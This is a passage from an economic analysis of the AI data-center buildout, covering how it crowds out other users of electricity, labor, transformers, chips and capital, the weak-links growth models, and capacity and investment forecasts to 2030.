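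The Federal Reserve could add to the pressure by raising interest rates, its usual response to lasting inflation. Higher rates reduce spending throughout the economy. Many Fed officials worry that demand for AI equipment will keep exceeding supply and push up prices, according to PBS's *Massive data center buildout poses latest inflation threat for consumers*. John Williams, the president of the New York Fed, said the central bank shouldn't ignore such inflation if it lasts.

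Higher interest rates would probably restrain home building more than AI construction. A company that expects very high returns from its computers will still build them at 7% or 8% interest, but many families will put off buying a house. The central bank would then make room for data centers by discouraging other construction.

Even a modest rise in interest rates would cost some households more than the increase in their electricity bills. On a new 30-year mortgage of $400,000, an increase from 6.5% to 7% adds about $133 a month, eight times the increase in the Texas electricity model. Only people who take out a new loan would pay this, and savers would earn more interest. The example is hypothetical, because the evidence that AI borrowing has already raised mortgage rates is much weaker than the evidence on electricity. Tariffs, government deficits and foreign demand for bonds also affect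 interest rates.

### A growing sector and a growing economy

A sector can grow by taking workers and materials from other sectors, even if the economy as a whole does not grow. In the United States, for example, spending on data center construction rose by tens of billions of dollars while total construction spending fell.

US output grew at a 4.3% annual rate in the third quarter of 2026, according to the government's revised estimate, helped by AI investment and consumer spending. Such rapid growth would be hard to explain if the buildout were only displacing other activity. A St. Louis Fed study cited by O'Trakoun found that AI-related investment added 0.97 percentage points to growth in the first three quarters of 2025.

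That number is probably higher than AI's true contribution. GDP excludes imports, so when an American company buys a $3 million rack of servers from Taiwan, investment and imports rise by the same amount and GDP doesn't change. Some of the workers and money would also have produced something else without the buildout. If an electrician leaves a factory project for a data center, the data center's contribution to growth includes work the economy would have had anyway.

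GDP also counts a data center when companies build it, whether or not it earns a profit. Growth in 2026 therefore shows that the country had enough workers and equipment to build a great deal, but not that the projects were worth building. That depends on whether AI later makes other industries more productive.

The transfers also benefit electricians, who earn more, and some people who would have had less work without data center jobs. High prices also pay for turbine, transformer and memory factories, new power plants and stronger power lines. If the AI boom ends, other industries will get most of that capacity at lower prices, though the investors who paid for it may lose money.

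### Who pays for the grid

If people outside the AI industry bear too much of the cost, they can vote to slow the buildout. Crosier and colleagues report that residential power bills rose 20% in parts of New Jersey, and that both candidates for governor in 2025 made electricity costs central to their campaigns. Watten and colleagues cite a poll in which roughly 70% of Americans opposed having a data center near them.

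Some of the anger is about regulated rates. When a utility builds a line for a data center, regulators decide which customers pay for it. Harvard ELI's *Extracting Profits from the Public* (2025) draws on nearly 50 regulatory cases and describes how ordinary rate rules and confidential contracts can shift a data center's costs onto other customers. Technology companies have repeatedly told regulators that they might build elsewhere if rates are unfavorable, which gives a state that wants the investment a reason to let other customers pay.

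In March 2026 Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed a Ratepayer Protection Pledge at the White House, promising not to pass the cost of powering their data centers on to other customers. Crampes and Estache (2026), in *On the predictability of the effects of data centers electricity demand shocks*, note that its details were still unknown. In their model, existing customers lose at first because a large new user competes for a fixed amount of power. They recover later only if the data center pays for its own capacity and doesn't have too much bargaining power over the utility.

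*From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong and colleagues, 2026) compares the rules of nine grid operators. In Ireland, data centers above a certain size have had to provide their own generation since December 2025. In Britain, new customers on local networks pay for reinforcement above a set cost. Since January 2026, the Netherlands has given homes, hospitals, schools and defense priority for grid connections. A Dutch data center can't pay to get connected ahead of a hospital, so this rule limits the buildout more than a charge would.

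AI companies could easily afford the full cost of the grid expansion. In the Texas model, the new plants and lines for all 38.9 gigawatts cost $4.54 billion a year, or about $117 million per gigawatt. A separate check of individual lines found another $32 billion of reinforcement, some of which may overlap with the first figure. At Epoch AI's yearly charge for long-lived facilities, that adds at most $108 million per gigawatt a year. Together, the two costs are less than 3% of the yearly cost of a one-gigawatt site. An increase of that size would reduce the amount of compute by 1% to 4% at demand elasticities of 0.5 to 1.5.

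Making data centers pay for transmission would still leave households with most of the increase. About two-thirds of it comes through the wholesale price, which all customers pay regardless of who pays for the lines. New generation lowers that price. In January 2026 the Department of Energy and several governors pressed data center companies to sign 15-year contracts with new power plants. The Information expected the contracts to lead to $15 billion of construction. The contracts help households only if the plants open on time, and because turbines are scarce, a data center may start using power years before its plant can supply any.

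Crowding out could also weaken demand for AI, because the businesses that buy AI services need workers, electricity and loans too. A manufacturer that pays more for all three has less to spend on software, and one that cancels a new factory has less work for AI to do. There is little sign of this yet. Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in a year, which far outweighs any plausible loss from its customers' higher electricity or labor costs. The effect would matter more if interest rates rose sharply, because AI companies' customers and lenders would then cut back at the same time.

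## Whether the limits tighten as the buildout grows tenfold

Doubling the price of transformers or construction labor in 2026 would add only about 3% to 5% to the cost of compute, because builders spend so little on each. But if the supply of one input grows more slowly than everything else for years, its price keeps rising and it makes up a growing share of the total cost. Doubling its price in 2035 may therefore add much more to the cost of compute than it would in 2026.

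### An input that starts at 5% of the cost

Suppose an input makes up 5% of the cost of compute and its supply never grows, while builders increase every other input tenfold. Economists usually describe such a case with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution (σ):

Y = [s F^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − s) X^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Y is the amount of compute, F is the fixed input, X is all other inputs combined, and s is the fixed input's initial cost share. Y, F and X all start at 1.

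If each input is paid what its last unit adds to output, the ratio of spending on the fixed input to spending on the other inputs is proportional to X^((1 − σ)/σ), where X is the quantity of the other inputs and σ is the elasticity of substitution. When σ is 0.5, the exponent is 1, so a tenfold rise in X raises the ratio tenfold. If the fixed input starts at 5% of spending, the ratio goes from 5:95 to 50:95 and the input's share rises to 34%. When σ is 0.25, the exponent is 3, and the same rise in X raises the ratio a thousandfold.

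| σ | Increase in compute | Fixed input's share of cost | Cost of a unit of compute | Ceiling with unlimited other inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 8.6-fold | 9% | 1.2 times the old | 160,000-fold |
| 0.5 | 6.9-fold | 34% | 2.1 times the old | 20-fold |
| 0.25 | 2.7-fold | 98% | 189 times the old | 2.7-fold |
| 0 | none | 100% | no limit | none |

The cost column assumes that the other inputs' prices stay the same. Nobody would pay 189 times the old price for compute, so at a σ of 0.25 builders would stop well before they had ten times as much of everything else. If customers would pay at most double, compute would grow 2.1-fold at a σ of 0.25 and 6.6-fold at 0.5. Doubling Epoch AI's figure of $8.5 billion per gigawatt per year gives $17 billion, about what Anthropic earned per gigawatt in the third quarter of 2026.

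How much compute grows also depends on how quickly the buildout happens. Earlier shortages suggest a σ of 0.3 to 0.5 over three years and 0.5 to 1 over ten. Compute would then grow 6.9-fold to 8.9-fold if builders take ten years to multiply the other inputs by ten, but only 3.5-fold to 6.9-fold if they take three.

### Weak links and bottlenecks in growth models

Growth economists apply the same function to whole economies, usually with human labor as the input that can't be multiplied. In 1967 William Baumol observed that industries with fast productivity growth, such as farming, often shrink as a share of the economy, while slower ones, such as many services, take up a larger share. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease.

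Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), combined Baumol's idea with automation. In their model, machines make some goods, a fixed number of workers make the rest, and σ is below 1. As machines multiply, the goods they make become cheap and spending shifts to the goods that still need workers. Therefore, "what is essential and yet hard to improve" holds back growth.

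The ratio of labor's income to machines' income rises with the number of machines per worker, raised to the same power, (1 − σ)/σ. But labor's share doesn't have to approach 100%, because automation keeps taking tasks away from workers. In one example, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, and labor ends up with about two-thirds of all income while doing an ever smaller part of the work. Data center builders do something similar when they move wiring work from the site into factories. If they keep moving it, electricians' share of the cost can stay stable even when the number of electricians hardly grows.

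Jones and Tonetti (2026) fitted a model of this kind to American data in *Past Automation and Future A.I*. They call the tasks weak links because, when σ is below 1, output stays finite even with an infinite amount of some tasks. They set σ at 0.3. At that value, the 5% input in the example above would rise to 92% of the cost and limit compute to 3.5 times its old level.

Part of their evidence for a low σ is that computers' share of American business income fell from 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, although computing power grew enormously. The formula predicts this for an input that becomes abundant. The share can rise when computers take on new work, which probably explains Epoch AI's finding that investment in computing infrastructure has doubled as a share of GDP during the AI boom.

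Jones and Tonetti also calculate that if American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, they would have lost 87% of their productivity growth up to 2023. Most of that growth came from automating more tasks rather than from using better machines for the same tasks. If AI continues this pattern, economic growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes, but not until around 2060. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) likewise argues that growth can't accelerate much until machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links.

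Others expect that to happen much sooner. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario, mainly because it predicts earlier automation. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the disagreement to how seriously each side takes weak links.

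*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo 2025) defines a type of work as a bottleneck if the economy can't keep growing indefinitely unless the amount of that work or its value also grows without limit. Its examples include producing energy and maintaining infrastructure. Hospitality and the arts are probably not bottlenecks, because the economy could grow without more of them and without their prices rising excessively.

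Under Restrepo's definition, energy can be a bottleneck whether it sets a hard limit on compute or only makes it more expensive. At a σ of 1, the 5% input is a bottleneck, but compute can still grow forever while the input's price climbs, and there is a hard limit only if σ is below 1.

Restrepo, a member of Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, assumes that computing resources grow without bound, and concludes that AI will eventually do all bottleneck work. He bases the assumption on past trends and on estimates that the world's computing capacity could rise from 10^21 operations per second to 10^54. This assumes an answer to the question of whether inputs such as transformers and permits could stop compute from growing. Restrepo concedes that one of his results, that workers as a group can't lose from advanced AI, doesn't hold if other finite resources matter, but he replies that AI would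 also help expand the supply of land and energy.

Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, changes the assumption about physical work. Workers keep a lasting share of income if some essential physical tasks are impossible to automate. If those tasks are only very hard to automate, automating them can still take a long time. In Bara's example, machines take over mental work after about 12 years and physical work after 92. Those timings depend on compute growing by 22% a year, far slower than it has recently, and on a guess that physical work needs ten million times as much computation per hour as mental work.

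Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a simulation of AI's effects on the world economy, treats labor as something AI can multiply. Users can add an input that never grows, such as land or natural resources, but they have limited control over how easily other inputs replace it. The model also makes fast investment expensive. Adding an amount I in a year to an existing stock K costs

I + aI²/(2K)

where a is roughly the number of years in which the stock could double without serious extra cost. If a is two years, for example, expanding the stock by 10% in a year raises the cost of the new capacity by 10%, while doubling the stock in a year doubles it. The premium for speed depends on the growth rate, so it shrinks when growth slows, however large the buildout has become. A premium caused by a fixed input keeps rising as long as everything else grows.

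### What could keep the shares small

The 5% input example holds σ constant, but builders find more substitutes over time. Jones and Tonetti make the same point about labor. Machines can replace workers more easily than the σ of 0.3 between tasks implies, because firms also change which tasks they give to machines.

Better chips reduce the need for several scarce inputs. The record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI, while the record for power has doubled every ten. At those rates, ten times as much computing needs only about five times as much power, and so perhaps half as many transformers, generators and electricians as it would if power also grew tenfold. Better chips don't reduce the need for chip factories as much, because part of the improvement comes from using more silicon.

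Even slow growth in the scarce input's supply allows much more compute. If that supply triples while the other inputs grow tenfold, compute grows 7.1-fold at a σ of 0.25, compared with 2.7-fold if the supply stays fixed. At a σ of 0.5, it grows 9-fold rather than 6.9-fold. Tripling the supply over ten years requires growth of less than 12% a year.

Suppliers have a strong reason to expand. Dwarkesh Patel calculated on the Dwarkesh Podcast that investing about $6 billion in chip factories is enough to produce a gigawatt of chips every year. Over five years, the chips would run for a total of 15 gigawatt-years. At his assumed revenue of $100 billion per gigawatt per year, they would earn $1.5 trillion. At the $50 billion that Dylan Patel reports for Anthropic's best-used capacity, they would earn $750 billion. Most of that money has to pay for data centers, power and research, but the chip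 factories are a tiny part of the cost.

Dylan Patel agrees that such profits will eventually bring more supply, but says the news takes a long time to reach the far end of the supply chain. Zeiss, which makes the mirrors for ASML's machines, accepted only during 2026 that it would need to supply enough for 100 machines a year by the end of the decade. Patel thinks an extra $10 billion would persuade Zeiss to expand faster, but he doesn't expect anyone to offer it within about three years, because capital is scarce too. ASML's plan to make 110 machines in 2028 suggests suppliers can move faster than he expects once they believe in the demand.

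AI could also do more of the building. Dwarkesh Patel cites the researcher Damon Binder, who used tables of what each industry buys from the others to study how fast a fully automated economy could grow. Patel concludes that it could double every year, because the number of workers would no longer limit growth. He expects this eventually, but not within five years. Full automation would require machines that can wire switchgear and wind transformer coils, so it offers little help with the shortages of the late 2020s.

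### How long other users can give way

Outbidding other users becomes harder as AI's share of an input grows. The next table starts with AI taking 10% of an input that has no substitutes, and uses the same illustrative elasticities as before (0.3 for supply and 0.5 for other users' demand).

| AI's use of the input | AI's share of all use | Input's price | Other users' purchases | Supply elasticity AI companies face |
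|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10% | – | – | 7.5 |
| 2 times | 19% | 1.1 times the old | 6% lower | 3.7 |
| 6.2 times | 50% | 2.1 times the old | 31% lower | 1.1 |
| 10 times | 68% | 3.6 times the old | 48% lower | 0.7 |
| 20 times | 89% | 15 times the old | 74% lower | 0.4 |

The price barely rises with the first doubling but quadruples with the last. If AI's use doubled every ten months, like power at the largest sites, its share would rise from 10% to 50% in a little over two years.

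If AI already takes half the supply of an input, as it does with memory, tenfold growth would multiply the price by 219, so in practice the growth would stop. But this result is very sensitive to how much suppliers respond to higher prices. With a supply elasticity of 1, which is more plausible over a decade than a year, the price would rise only about fivefold.

### Forecasts to 2030

Dylan Patel said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that he expects the world to add about 30 gigawatts of AI capacity in 2026, 50 in 2027, 70 in 2028 and 90 to 100 in 2029. He thinks yearly additions can keep rising after that, but says it is hard to predict more than four years ahead. SemiAnalysis's forecast of 84 gigawatts for the United States in 2030 implies about 120 for the world.

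On this path, yearly construction roughly triples by 2029 and quadruples by 2030. Total capacity grows much faster because each year's sites add to the earlier ones. It rises from about 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, to about 275 at the end of 2029. By the end of 2029, the buildout will therefore need about three times as many electricians, transformers and chips per year, but about nine times as much electricity.

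Growth also slows in percentage terms. The 2026 additions roughly double existing capacity, while the 2029 additions expand it by about half. In *GATE*'s formula, with *a* set to two years, the premium for speed falls from 100% to a little over 50%. Shortages that exist because factories couldn't expand in time should therefore ease, even though the buildout is larger.

The largest sites can't keep growing at their recent pace for long unless the whole buildout speeds up. The biggest in November 2026, built by Amazon for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, had about 1,037 megawatts of IT power, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). If the largest site's power kept doubling every ten months, it would pass 10 gigawatts in August 2029 and reach about 31 gigawatts at the end of 2030. Epoch AI compares that to the peak demand of New York State,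 and it would be more than a quarter of the capacity the world would add that year. A single site needs its own grid connection, gas supply and local consent, so growth in the largest site's power will probably slow before growth in the total does.

### Which inputs would have to grow

If AI's use of an input grows tenfold and other users keep what they have, total supply must grow by nine times AI's current share of use (θ). Supply must grow 45% for an input of which AI uses 5%, and 900% for one that only AI companies use. The table compares this with yearly construction of 100 gigawatts, about what Patel expects around 2029.

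| Input | AI's share of use | Extra supply for 100 gigawatts a year | Extra supply for 300 gigawatts a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricians (US) | 2–6% | 5–14% | 20–55% |
| Transformers (one maker's sales) | 20% | about 50% | 180% |
| Lithography machines | about a third | about 80% | 300% |
| Memory | 50–70% | 120–160% | 450–630% |
| AI processors | 100% | 230% | 900% |

These numbers are based on the assumptions that each gigawatt will keep needing the same amount of every input and that AI's share of one transformer maker's business is typical. That maker may sell more to data centers than others do.

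Even a small percentage can be hard to reach. Building ten times as much in the United States would employ about 160,000 to 450,000 additional electricians, two to six times the growth the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects over ten years. At 100 gigawatts a year, higher pay and overtime could cover much of the shortfall.

Chip production needs to grow far more, but chipmakers already depend on AI and are building for it. The lithography machines expected by 2030 could support 100 gigawatts a year but not 300. If ASML ships 110 new machines a year and they run at today's speeds, it would take until about 2035 to supply enough for 300 gigawatts a year as well as everyone else's needs.

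Electricity supply has to grow with total capacity. American data centers of all kinds used about 4.8% of the country's electricity in 2025. If their use grew ninefold, the country would need about 38% more generation. This is somewhat too high, because non-AI servers won't grow as fast. Building 100 gigawatts of data centers a year takes 160 to 175 gigawatts of new generators annually, on the earlier assumptions about cooling and spare capacity. That is almost three times what the three largest turbine makers could produce together. Other kinds of generator and new turbine makers would have to provide the rest.

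The buildout would also need a much larger share of the world's savings. At $50 billion per gigawatt, 100 gigawatts a year costs $5 trillion. Dylan Patel puts the total at $7 trillion to $10 trillion once companies also pay for buildings and power plants that open in later years. The upper figure would be close to a tenth of the world economy. It depends on yearly construction continuing to grow by about half, which is faster than Patel forecasts for 2029, so $5 trillion to $7 trillion fits his forecast better. AI companies could borrow easily in 2026 partly because computing infrastructure took only 1.4% of American GDP. They can't count on the same terms when they need several times as much, because the world's savers can't expand the supply of savings the way a turbine maker can expand production by building another factory.
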